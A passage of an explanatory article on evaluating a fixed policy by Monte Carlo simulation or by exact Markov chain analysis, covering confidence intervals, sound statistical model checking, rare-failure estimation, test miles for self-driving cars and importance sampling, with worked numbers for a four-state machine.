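# Evaluating a policy by simulation or by exact Markov chain analysis: accuracy, cost and use in safety evaluation

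## A policy, its Markov chain and its value

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in every situation a system can be in. Examples include a robot's control program and the cockpit logic that issues warnings to climb or descend. Policy evaluation determines how a fixed policy performs, such as how much it achieves on average or how likely it is to end in an accident. There are two main methods. In Monte Carlo evaluation, an engineer runs the policy many times, usually in a computer simulation, and averages the results. In exact analysis, an engineer who knows the probabilities of all the random events involved writes down the Markov chain that the policy and environment form together, then solves a set of equations for the answer. Both methods evaluate the same quantity, but they differ in their accuracy, the resources they require and how much one has to know before starting.

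### States, actions and policies

The environment is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a numerical reward for each state and action. A negative reward acts as a penalty.

Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), in the textbook chapter *Policy Validation*, illustrate all of these parts with a simple aircraft problem. An intruder approaches the pilot's aircraft head-on at constant horizontal speed. The state consists of the altitude difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft, the last advisory to the pilot, and the seconds left until the aircraft meet. The actions are "climb", "descend" and "no advisory". There is a penalty of 1 if the intruder is within 50 metres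 when the time runs out, and 0.01 for each change of advisory.

The process is Markov if the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. Whoever chooses the states must therefore include in them everything about the past that still matters. The aircraft's state includes the last advisory because, without it, nobody could tell whether a new advisory counts as a change.

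A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action, written π(a|s). One policy in the aircraft problem is a threshold rule. If the altitude difference is below 50 metres and fewer than 30 seconds remain, it advises a climb when one's own aircraft is higher and a descent otherwise. A neural network that maps the state to probabilities for the three actions is also a policy, however many layers it has.

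### How a fixed policy produces a Markov chain

An MDP by itself does not determine what will happen, because somebody still has to choose the actions. Once a policy makes all the choices, only chance is left, and the result is a Markov chain: a set of states with one fixed probability for each move from one state to another. The term for it is the induced Markov chain. Its transition probabilities are

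P(s, s′) = Σ π(a|s) T(s, a, s′), with the sum running over all actions a.

The probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum, over all actions, of the probability that the policy takes the action in s times the probability that the action leads to s′. Gross and Spieker (2024) give an example with four positions in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. From position A, the action "up" leads to B with probability 0.2, and "down" never leads to B. The policy takes "up" in A with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The probabilities for every pair of states form the transition matrix P, a square table in which every row adds up to 1. The expected reward R(s) is the average of the rewards for the actions in s, weighted by the probability that the policy takes each one.

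Simplifying a random policy by keeping only its most probable action in each state gives a different chain, and sometimes a very different answer. In a game where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, Gross and Spieker computed the probability that a trained policy would ever collide with one. The result was 0 when they kept only the most probable actions and 1 when they included every action with a positive probability. The difference is presumably due to the lack of a time limit, since the policy will eventually take even its rare actions if the game goes on long enough.

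### The value, written in two ways

One run of the chain produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their total, usually with a discount:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less and keeps the total finite when a run never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. If every run is certain to end, γ can be 1, and the return is then the plain sum of the rewards.

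The return varies from run to run. The value V(s) is its expected amount over runs that start in state s. Written as an average over all possible runs, it is

V(s) = Σ Pr(run) × G(run).

The probability of a run is the product of the transition probabilities along it. An interesting system has too many runs to list, but it is easy to draw some at random, and Monte Carlo evaluation averages the returns of these sampled runs. Homma and Brunskill (2018), in the lecture notes *Model Free Policy Evaluation*, explain the method with a commute. A simulator of traffic, weather and roadworks generates the journey many times, and the mean of the journey times is the estimate. Similarly, to evaluate a policy from state s, we follow it from s until the run ends, record the return, repeat this many times and average the returns. Each run must end, because otherwise there is no complete return to record.

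There is another way to write the value, which does not mention whole runs at all. Split the return into the reward of the present step and everything that comes after it. Because the process is Markov, the expected amount of "everything after" depends only on the state that comes next, and for that state it is simply the value again. Hence

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′), or for all states at once, V = R + γPV.

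This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. A chain with n states gives n linear equations in n unknowns, which exact analysis solves. These equations have exactly one solution if γ is below 1, or if every run is certain to end and the value of the final states is set to 0.

A process with a single active state is enough to check that the two expressions agree. Suppose it stops with probability 0.1 after each step and earns an undiscounted reward of 1 per step. Averaging over runs means summing k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.1 over every possible length k, which gives 10. The Bellman equation is V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. The second calculation is much shorter, but it requires knowing the 0.9 probability of continuing. Someone who could only observe runs would have to estimate the value by averaging. The second calculation also requires the Markov property, which averaging over runs does not, as Brunskill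 (2026) points out in the lecture slides *Model-Free Policy Evaluation*.

### An accident probability is a value

The same definitions cover safety questions. If the reward is 1 on entering the accident state and 0 everywhere else, γ is 1, and the run ends at the accident so that no accident counts twice, then every run has a return of 1 or 0. The average return is the fraction of runs that end in an accident, so the value of a state is the probability of an accident from that state onwards.

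The result here is a probability only without the discount. With γ = 0.99, an accident on the hundredth step would count as only about 0.37 of an accident.

Verification researchers call this quantity a reachability probability, the chance that a system ever enters a given set of states. It is central to their field because many other questions about long-run behaviour reduce to variants of it, as *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* notes. It also matches how engineers state safety requirements. In the survey *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) connect it to safety integrity levels, the acceptable probabilities or rates of failure behind many technical standards.

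The calculation gives one value per state, so it maps the danger as well as providing an overall figure. For the aircraft, *Policy Validation* plots the collision probability from each starting state. An optimised policy is quite safe if more than 20 seconds remain. With less time, even this policy cannot prevent some collisions, because the aircraft cannot accelerate fast enough. The threshold rule is much riskier, particularly when one's own aircraft is climbing at 5 metres per second, the intruder is below, and there is still plenty of time. It is risky there partly because it does not use vertical speed. The overall figure is the sum of the state values, each weighted by the probability of starting in that state.

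### A four-state example

A deliberately small chain will serve for comparing the methods in numbers. A machine carries out a task and is in one of four states. "Working" is normal operation. "Degraded" means that a fault has appeared, from which the machine usually recovers. "Finished" and "accident" are final. At each step the machine moves with these probabilities:

| From | to working | to degraded | to finished | to accident |
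|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Degraded | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers already include the effect of the policy. A rule that responded to faults more slowly would produce a different row for "degraded". The chain is absorbing because every run eventually enters a state that it cannot leave, so no discount is necessary.

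For a machine that starts in "working", we want to find the probability that the run ends in an accident and the mean number of steps until it ends, with or without an accident. For the accident probability, the reward is 1 on the move from "degraded" to "accident", so the expected reward R is 0.01 in "degraded" and 0 in the other states. For the number of steps, R is 1 in "working" and "degraded" and 0 in the two final states.

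An accident takes two unlikely events, a fault and then a failure before recovery. The shortest route, straight from "working" to "degraded" to "accident", has probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The full probability is larger, about 1 in 911, because the fault can appear at any step and can last for several. The mean length of a run is about ten steps. Every simulated run gives information about the mean length, but very few end in an accident, so simulation needs many more runs to estimate the accident probability to the same relative accuracy.

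### What the evaluator has to work with

Which method is open to an evaluator depends first of all on access to the environment.

Sometimes the transition probabilities are known, for example from the failure rates of components, the specification of a protocol, or the rules of a game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list applications that include an airbag system, spacecraft designs, and pacemakers joined to a probabilistic model of the heart. The chain can be built without understanding how the policy works. Gross and Spieker query a trained neural network at each state the policy can reach, read off the action probabilities, and use them to build the chain. The network can be any size, but the states and actions must be discrete, and the network must decide from the present state alone.

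Often the transition probabilities are unknown and only a simulator is available. A driving simulator, for example, draws the next traffic scene at random from probabilities that nobody has listed. Corso, Moss, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, explain that this is common with autonomous vehicles and aircraft because the systems are frequently too complex for formal verification, and testing them in the real world during development can be too dangerous. Engineers use such simulators to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, or to estimate the probability of failure. Only the last is policy evaluation in the sense meant here, since finding a crash may leave its probability unknown. The Markov property can still help. Corso, Kochenderfer and Lee (2020) wanted the whole distribution of failures of an autonomous vehicle, and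 showed that if the policy and simulator are both Markov, it is enough to estimate the failure probability at each state.

Evaluation is hardest when the evaluator has only recorded runs. The evaluator can average their returns, or count how often each state followed each other state and solve the resulting learned chain, but cannot collect more runs if the estimate is too rough. The runs may also come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Homma and Brunskill give a medical example, in which the evaluator has data on patients treated under one policy and wants to know how another would have done.

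These kinds of access limit the choice of method but do not fully determine it. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can either compute the value exactly or simulate runs, and Brunskill remarks that averaging runs is sometimes the better option.

### Two neighbouring subjects

Markov chain Monte Carlo also combines a Markov chain with Monte Carlo simulation, but its purpose is to draw samples from a probability distribution when doing so directly is hard. A statistician constructs a chain whose long-run behaviour matches that distribution and uses the states it visits as samples. Successive samples are usually correlated. In policy evaluation, the policy and the environment determine the chain, the chain's behaviour is itself the object of interest, and the simulated runs are independent of each other.

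Searching for a better policy is also a separate matter. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear trend in their field from checking a fixed system towards computing a policy that meets a specification. Computing a policy requires finding the best action in every state, which makes the equations nonlinear. It also changes what the result describes. In a game where a chicken has to cross a busy road, Gross and Spieker found that their trained policy succeeded with probability 0.7. When they left the policy out and allowed every action, the software returned 1.0, which describes the game rather than the trained policy.

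## Why averaging runs gains accuracy slowly

An engineer who averages 1,000 runs today and another 1,000 tomorrow will get two slightly different answers, even though neither the policy nor the simulator has changed. The spread of these answers depends on how much the return varies from run to run and on the number of runs. Adding runs reduces the spread slowly, which accounts for most of the computing time that Monte Carlo evaluation needs.

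### The square-root law

Suppose that N runs are independent and that their returns have variance σ². Variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of the N returns has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N for the average. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the average and the true value:

standard error = σ/√N.

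Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs. Getting one more correct decimal digit takes 100 times as many, because the error must be ten times smaller. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a large chain needs no more runs than a small one if their returns have the same variance.

Solving the chain in the four-state example exactly gives a mean run length of about 10.1 steps and a standard deviation of about 9.6. By the central limit theorem, the average of many runs is approximately normally distributed, so it lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true mean about 95% of the time. To estimate the mean length to within 0.1 step, the engineer needs (1.96 × 9.6 / 0.1)², or about 35,400 runs. Estimating it to within 0.01 step takes about 3.5 million. A computer can easily simulate this machine that many times, but with a traffic simulator that takes one second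 per run, 35,400 runs would take about ten hours and 3.5 million about 41 days.

In practice the engineer does not know σ either and must estimate it from the runs. Brunskill lists high variance as the first limitation of Monte Carlo evaluation and warns that the method may be impractical when data are expensive or the stakes are high.

### A guaranteed number of runs for probabilities

If the value is a probability, every return is 0 or 1, and there is a guarantee that needs neither σ nor the normal approximation. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, derive it from a result that Okamoto proved in 1959. The chance that the observed fraction exceeds the true probability by ε or more is at most e^(−2Nε²). The same limit applies to falling short by ε, so the chance of an error in either direction is at most 2e^(−2Nε²).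 Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for N gives the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), it gives these numbers:

| Error ε | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | about 1.84 million |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer additional runs than improving the accuracy, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence at ε = 0.01 roughly doubles the number of runs, to about 38,000.

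Here ε is an absolute error. An error of 0.01 is about nine times the machine's accident probability of 1 in 911, so when a probability is small, the error should be measured relative to it.

### Intervals that fail near 0 and 1

The bound is wasteful because it uses one formula for every possible probability. Most textbooks teach the normal approximation, which estimates the variance from the observed fraction p̂ and gives the interval p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). This approximation works well when p̂ is near one half and N is large, but it can fail badly when p̂ is near 0 or 1.

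For example, there is a one-in-three chance of seeing no accident in 1,000 runs of the machine. Then p̂ and the estimated variance are both 0, so the "95% interval" contains only the number 0. Across all possible outcomes, the interval contains the true accident probability only about 67% of the time.

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method avoids this by working backwards from the count. Suppose that k of N runs ended in an accident. The upper end of the interval is the accident probability at which k or fewer accidents would happen only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the probability at which k or more would happen only 2.5% of the time (or 0 if k is 0). For no accidents in 1,000 runs, this gives an interval of 0 to 0.0037 rather than a single point. For one accident, it gives about 0.00003 to 0.0056.

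The coverage of a confidence interval is the fraction of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that several popular intervals reach 95% coverage only on average over all possible probabilities. A safety claim usually concerns one system with one fixed probability, so good coverage at 0.5 doesn't help when the system fails once in a thousand runs. The Clopper–Pearson interval has at least the stated coverage for every probability, and often more.

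This guarantee requires few extra runs. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the interval is widest when exactly half the runs are successes, so an engineer can calculate the number of runs needed for that worst case in advance. At 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, it is 9,701. The normal approximation would give 9,604, and the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound would give 18,445. There is little reason to prefer either, except that the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound is easy to calculate by hand.

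The same paper also lists the Wilson interval with continuity correction, an adjusted normal approximation, as reliable for every probability. Budde and colleagues disagree, because the interval's coverage falls slightly below the stated confidence level when that level is high and the probability is close to 0 or 1.

### Sound statistical model checking

Statistical model checking is meant to provide a stated error and a stated confidence. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if it does so whatever the true value is. They surveyed the default methods of the tools in use and found many unsound. To estimate a probability from a number of runs fixed by the user, five of eight tools used a sound method, and three of those five used the wasteful Okamoto bound. When the user fixes the error and the tool determines the number of runs, only two of ten were sound.

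Mean rewards are harder to estimate than probabilities because a rare run can have an enormous return. Budde and colleagues built a small chain in which a large reward lies on a path with a probability of one in a thousand. After 500 runs, the usual 95% interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time, which is roughly the chance that 500 runs include the rare path at all. When they do not include it, the data contain no sign of the missing reward.

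They then tested 44 cases of more ordinary models from a standard benchmark collection, repeating a 1,000-run evaluation 5,000 times for each. The normal interval's coverage averaged 94.6% and was 90.8% in the worst case. The shortfall was statistically significant in 10 of the 44 cases. So the normal approximation is usually nearly right for means, and with 35,400 runs it is good enough for estimating the machine's mean run length. It is not good enough for a safety case, because nobody can tell from the runs alone whether the system is one of the exceptions.

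A sound interval for a mean requires a known range for the return. For returns between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality, which generalises Okamoto's, gives N ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). Without an upper limit b, sampling alone can support only a lower bound on a mean of non-negative returns. Limits on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward can remove this restriction in principle, but the resulting cut-off is too large to use in practice, exceeding 10⁸ blocks of steps for a chain with five states.

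### Stopping early

Recomputing the normal interval for an accident probability after every run, and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough, can end the evaluation far too early. If the first two runs have no accident, the interval has zero width, and the evaluation stops with an estimate of 0.

Better intervals do not fully solve the problem, because the moment of stopping depends on the same data as the estimate. In the 44 benchmark cases, stopping once a normal interval was narrow enough reduced the worst coverage to 72.3%. Even Clopper–Pearson intervals lose their guarantee when used this way. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for the standard intervals at a high enough confidence level, there are some true probabilities for which someone who keeps checking is certain to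 eventually see the interval exclude the true value. A 95% guarantee covers only one check, at a time chosen in advance, and each further check adds another chance of error.

The simplest remedy is to plan the looks and divide the error probability among them. With ten looks at δ = 0.05, each gets 0.005, and the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound for ε = 0.01 rises from 18,445 runs to about 30,000. The engineer may be able to stop sooner if the looks use intervals that adapt to the data. Another sound method is to assign part of the error probability to a rough estimate, then use that estimate to calculate how many more runs are needed.

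With a confidence sequence, the engineer can check the results as often as they like. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a sequence of intervals, one for each number of runs, with no limit on the number of runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of the intervals contain the true value, so the engineer can stop at any time and for any reason.

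Such a sequence can be constructed by betting. To test whether the accident probability could be q, the engineer imagines a gambler who starts with 1 dollar. Before each run, the gambler uses the earlier runs to estimate the probability of an accident. After the run, her money is multiplied by the probability she gave the outcome, divided by its probability under q. If q is correct, the game is fair and her chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The engineer therefore rejects every q against which she reaches 20 dollars, and the remaining values form the 95% interval. The true probability has at most a 5% chance of ever being rejected, however long the evaluation continues.

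The intervals have to be somewhat wider than intervals meant to be checked only once. At best their width shrinks like √(ln ln N / N), and ln ln N grows slowly, reaching only 2.6 at a million runs. If the normal approximation is acceptable, *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives a version that covers many more kinds of estimate, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

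Kueffner and colleagues report that their implementation needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. However, their task differs from averaging a fixed policy's returns, because their algorithm explores an MDP with unknown transition probabilities and estimates the best achievable probability of reaching a goal. The baseline is also weak. They scored each method by the ratio of its sample count to that of the best method on each model. The new method scored 1.3 and their reimplementation of a 2019 method scored 50, but a better-tuned version of the older approach scored 5.9. The reduction is four- to fivefold against that version. For a fixed policy in a simulator, one can sample whole runs, and the main benefit of a confidence sequence is the freedom to stop at any time.

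### Quantiles and tail averages

A mean can hide what a safety engineer most wants to know, such as how long the slowest 5% of runs take. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers the whole distribution of returns at once. For every number x, compare the fraction of observed returns up to x with the true probability of a return up to x. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest of all these differences is no more than

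Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

This is the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound solved for the error. The 18,445 runs that are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.01 are therefore also enough to estimate the entire distribution to within 0.01. In the four-state example, 95% of runs end within 29 steps. With 18,445 runs, an engineer could expect to place this 95% quantile between about 27 and 31 steps.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the inequality to obtain quantiles and tail averages from one set of runs, without dividing the error probability among these estimates. In a coupon-collecting model with 17 billion states, 1,000 runs bounded the 30% quantile of the number of draws between 10 and 11, and the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes between 7.28 and 9.21. The overall mean was estimated at 12.90, with a lower bound of 11.82 but no upper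 bound.

Tail averages work here because they concern the low end of the distribution of returns, which cannot fall below zero. If losses have no known upper limit, the average of the highest 5% of losses has the same difficulty as the mean.

### Long runs and the bias from cutting them short

A long horizon can increase the computation needed in two ways, since each run takes longer and its return can vary more. The earlier example process, which earns 1 per step and stops with probability 0.1 after each step, has a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 9.5, so an accuracy of ±0.1 takes about 34,600 runs. If the stopping probability is 0.01, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 99.5. The same accuracy then takes 3.8 million runs, each ten times as long on average, so the total number of simulated steps increases by a factor of 1,100. If an error of 1% of the mean is acceptable,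 the longer horizon requires hardly any more runs, but each run still takes ten times as many steps on average.

The variance of a run's return depends on whether good and bad steps cancel out. With γ = 0.99 and rewards that vary independently from step to step, the return has about 50 times the variance of a single reward. If one early event fixes the reward for the rest of the run, the return has 10,000 times that variance.

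An obvious way to save time is to stop each run after H steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, the discarded part of the return is at most

γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, keeping this below 0.01 takes 917 steps. At γ = 0.9, it takes only 66.

Cutting runs short biases the estimate, and doing more runs reduces the random error but not this bias. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. In the four-state example, stopping every run at 20 steps reduces the mean length from 10.1 to 8.8. Stopping at 50 steps reduces it by 0.055, which hardly matters if the target is ±0.1. But if an engineer does 3.5 million runs to reach ±0.01 and stops them at 50 steps, the resulting interval will almost certainly exclude the true mean.

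### The backgammon rollouts

Backgammon was an early, clear example of how much computation this takes. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) describes experiments on IBM supercomputers. To choose a move, the program tried each legal move and played the game to the end many times with random dice, using a fixed policy for both sides. Backgammon players call this a rollout. The program then chose the move with the best average result.

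A typical position has about 20 legal moves, and the good ones often differ by only about 0.01 points in expected result. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that each move needs 10,000 or more games, or hundreds of thousands for one decision. This estimate is, if anything, too low for an evenly balanced position. A game is worth 1, 2 or 3 points to the winner, so when the expected result is close to zero, the standard deviation of a single game's result is about 1 or more. The standard error after 10,000 games is then about 0.01 or more, as large as the difference between the moves. Separating two such moves at 95% confidence would take about 77,000 independent games for each.

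They reduced the number of simulated games to tens of thousands per decision by monitoring the averages and dropping moves that were very unlikely to be best, or too close to the best to matter. Repeatedly checking the averages like this undermines a confidence guarantee, but it did little harm here because a mistake only meant playing one slightly worse move. The fixed policy still had to make about a million decisions for every real move, because each simulated game involved 25 to 30 decisions.

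Testing the resulting player also took a long time. A match of 5,000 games ran for about 350 hours on 32 processors and gave the player's average score with a standard error of about 0.02 points. By the square-root law, one more digit of accuracy would have taken about four years on the same machine.

The larger neural networks were at least 100 times slower, which made full rollouts impractical. Tesauro and Galperin therefore stopped each game after a few steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. This shortened each trial, reduced its variance and made the method at least ten times faster, but any bias in the network's estimates carried over into the results. The bias seems to have been small. With 11-step rollouts, a network with 10 hidden units lost 0.0032 points per move on a set of test positions, compared with 0.0152 without rollouts. A larger network did better,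 but that result is less convincing because the same network had produced the data for grading the moves.

### Reducing the variance

The standard error is σ/√N, so an engineer can also lower it by reducing σ. One way is to use a control variate, a second quantity that is correlated with the return and has a known mean. In the four-state example, this can be the run length of a simpler machine that never develops a fault and finishes with probability 0.1 at each step, which gives a mean of exactly 10. The engineer simulates both machines with the same random number at each step, so that whenever the real machine finishes from "working", the simple one finishes too. If the random numbers are matched suitably, the two machines stop at the same step in about 99 runs out of 100. The engineer subtracts the simple machine's run length from the real machine's in each run, averages the differences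 and adds 10.

The difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4 steps, compared with 9.6 for the length itself. An accuracy of ±0.1 now takes about 730 runs instead of 35,400, though the normal approximation is rough here because only six or seven of these runs would have a nonzero difference. An accuracy of ±0.01 still takes 100 times as many runs, about 73,000, because the control variate reduces σ but the error still falls as 1/√N.

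The same holds for common random numbers, which are useful for comparing two policies. The engineer tests both policies with the same weather, traffic or dice, so a difficult scenario affects both returns and largely cancels out of the difference. If the returns have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a tenth of the variance it would have with separate random numbers, and the comparison needs a tenth as many runs for the same accuracy.

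### Runs that are not independent

Correlation between the runs of a single policy has the opposite effect. If every pair of returns has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, the variance of the average approaches ρσ² instead of 0. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 35,400 runs of the example are about as precise as 100 independent ones, and the margin of error is ±1.9 steps instead of ±0.1. Runs can be correlated when a whole batch shares something drawn at random only once, such as a road surface or a sensor calibration. More runs with the same calibration will not help. The engineer has to draw new calibrations and treat each batch as a single observation when calculating the standard error.

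A run may visit a state several times, and the returns that follow those visits are also correlated because they overlap. Using only the first visit in each run gives an unbiased estimate. Using every visit introduces some bias, but Brunskill notes that the estimate still converges to the true value and often has a smaller mean squared error. The visits should not be counted as independent runs when calculating a confidence interval.

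### Quasi-Monte Carlo

Quasi-Monte Carlo can improve the rate at which the error shrinks by replacing the random numbers with points chosen to cover the range of possibilities evenly, without the gaps and clusters of random draws. If each run uses d random numbers, the error after N runs is at most a constant times (ln N)ᵈ/N. For small d this bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/N, so one more digit of accuracy takes little more than ten times as many runs, instead of 100 times as many.

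The conditions are demanding. The return must change in a sufficiently regular way with the random numbers, and either d must be small or only a few of the numbers can matter much. At d = 10 and a million runs, (ln N)ᵈ/N is about 250,000, so the bound guarantees nothing, although the actual error may be much smaller. A run of the four-state machine uses about ten random numbers on average, with no upper limit on how many. An accident indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at some boundary, which usually violates the regularity condition.

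## Rare failures and the cost of seeing them

In the four-state example, 910 of every 911 runs end without an accident on average. If each run takes one second, an accident occurs about once every 15 minutes, and a good estimate needs hundreds of accidents. The engineer can do the extra runs, settle for an upper limit on the probability, or make accidents common in the simulation and then correct the estimate for that change.

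### Accuracy relative to the probability

When every return is 0 or 1 and the probability of failure is p, the variance of a return is p(1 − p). By the square-root law, the standard error after N runs is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, √((1 − p)/(pN)). For the estimate to lie within a fraction r of the true probability, z times this quantity must be at most r, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for N gives

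N ≈ z²(1 − p)/(p r²).

For an error of ±10% at 95% confidence, the formula gives these numbers:

| Failure probability | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 3,500 |
| 1 in 100 | about 38,000 |
| 1 in 911 (the machine) | about 350,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 384 million |

The machine takes about ten steps per run, so 350,000 runs amount to about 3.5 million steps. Estimating its mean run length to within 1% took only 35,400 runs. A rough estimate of the accident probability, to within 50%, takes about 14,000 runs.

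For small p, the expected number of failures, N × p, is close to z²/r², so the engineer needs to see about 384 accidents for a precision of ±10%, however rare accidents are. After k failures, the relative standard error is about 1/√k. In the aircraft example in *Policy Validation*, 10,000 simulated encounters produced only three collisions, which gave a relative standard error of 0.578. The same runs gave a good estimate of how often the pilot receives an advisory, because advisories are common. In *Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems*, Waddoups, Boe and colleagues (2025) simulate voltage noise in a computer chip's communication network and warn that models with rare events may take hundreds of thousands of runs.

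The formula requires p, which the engineer does not know in advance. One solution is to fix the number of failures instead of the number of runs, for example by running the simulation until the 400th accident. The smaller p is, the more runs this tends to take. Unlike stopping when an interval looks narrow, this method gives a relative error that the engineer can calculate in advance. If the 400th accident happens on run N, then 399/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p.

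### When no run fails

Often there are no failures to count. A run avoids failure with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability after n runs without a failure is about 3/n, or 0.003 for 1,000 runs. (The Clopper–Pearson limit is higher, at 0.0037, because half of that interval's 5% error is assigned to the lower end.) A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

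After n runs without a failure, the true probability p could be zero or just below the limit of 3/n, so the limit is not an estimate of p. Since the machine completes 1,000 runs without a failure a third of the time, a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 911. The rule also applies only to the conditions that the engineer simulated, so a thousand clean runs in dry weather give no limit on the probability of failure in rain.

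A good system can easily fail such a test. To show that the accident probability is below 1 in 500, the engineer needs about 1,500 runs without an accident. The machine's accident probability is 1 in 911, which is below that limit, but it has only a 19% chance of completing 1,500 runs without an accident.

Repeating the test after each repair causes the opposite problem. Suppose a system's failure probability is exactly 3/n, which gives it a 5% chance of passing a test of n runs. If the engineer changes something after each failed test without making the system any safer, the system has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. The final clean record is then much weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

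### Test miles for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied these formulas to road testing. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

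Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reported about 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. That is still less than half of the required 275 million miles. At the human rate, only 1.4 deaths would be expected over 127 million miles. One death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Less serious events are much easier to measure. Human drivers had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the corresponding test needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Using injuries to judge the risk of death assumes that the two are related in the same way for software as for people, which may not be true. The calculation also treats all miles as equal, although a taxi fleet drives mostly in cities and its software changes every few months.

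### Importance sampling

In a simulator, the engineer can make failures more frequent on purpose. Importance sampling simulates the system with altered transition probabilities P′ and gives each run a weight that corrects for the alteration. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by the same quantity:

V = Σ P(run) G(run) = Σ P′(run) × [P(run)/P′(run)] × G(run).

The right-hand side is an average over runs of the altered system, with each return weighted by the likelihood ratio P(run)/P′(run). This ratio is the product, over all steps of the run, of the real transition probability divided by the altered one. The average of the weighted returns is unbiased for any P′, as long as every run that can end in failure in the real system is also possible in the altered one.

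Here are three alterations of the machine:

| Move | Real | Reasonable | Perfect | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working to working | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.001 |
| Working to degraded | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.999 |
| Working to finished | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Degraded to working | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.082 | 0.0005 |
| Degraded to degraded | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| Degraded to accident | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.828 | 0.999 |

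With the reasonable alteration, about 85% of runs end in an accident. A run that goes from "working" to "degraded" to "accident" has weight (0.01/0.10) × (0.01/0.50) = 0.002, so the engineer adds 0.002 to the total instead of 1. Runs that finish normally add 0. The engineer now needs about 270 runs for an accuracy of ±10% at 95% confidence, compared with 350,000 for the real machine.

The perfect alteration needs only one run. It multiplies each transition probability by the accident probability of the state where the move ends, divided by that of the state where it starts. The accident probability is 1/911 from "working", 11/911 from "degraded", 1 from "accident" and 0 from "finished". For example, the probability of moving from "working" to "degraded" becomes 0.01 × 11 = 0.11. The probability of moving to "finished" becomes 0, which is allowed because runs that finish normally add nothing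 to the total.

Every run of this altered machine ends in an accident. In a run's weight, the accident probability of each intermediate state appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so these probabilities cancel. This leaves the accident probability of the first state divided by that of the last, which is 1/911 for every run. The estimate therefore has no random error, but to construct the alteration the engineer had to know the accident probability of every state, including the probability being estimated.

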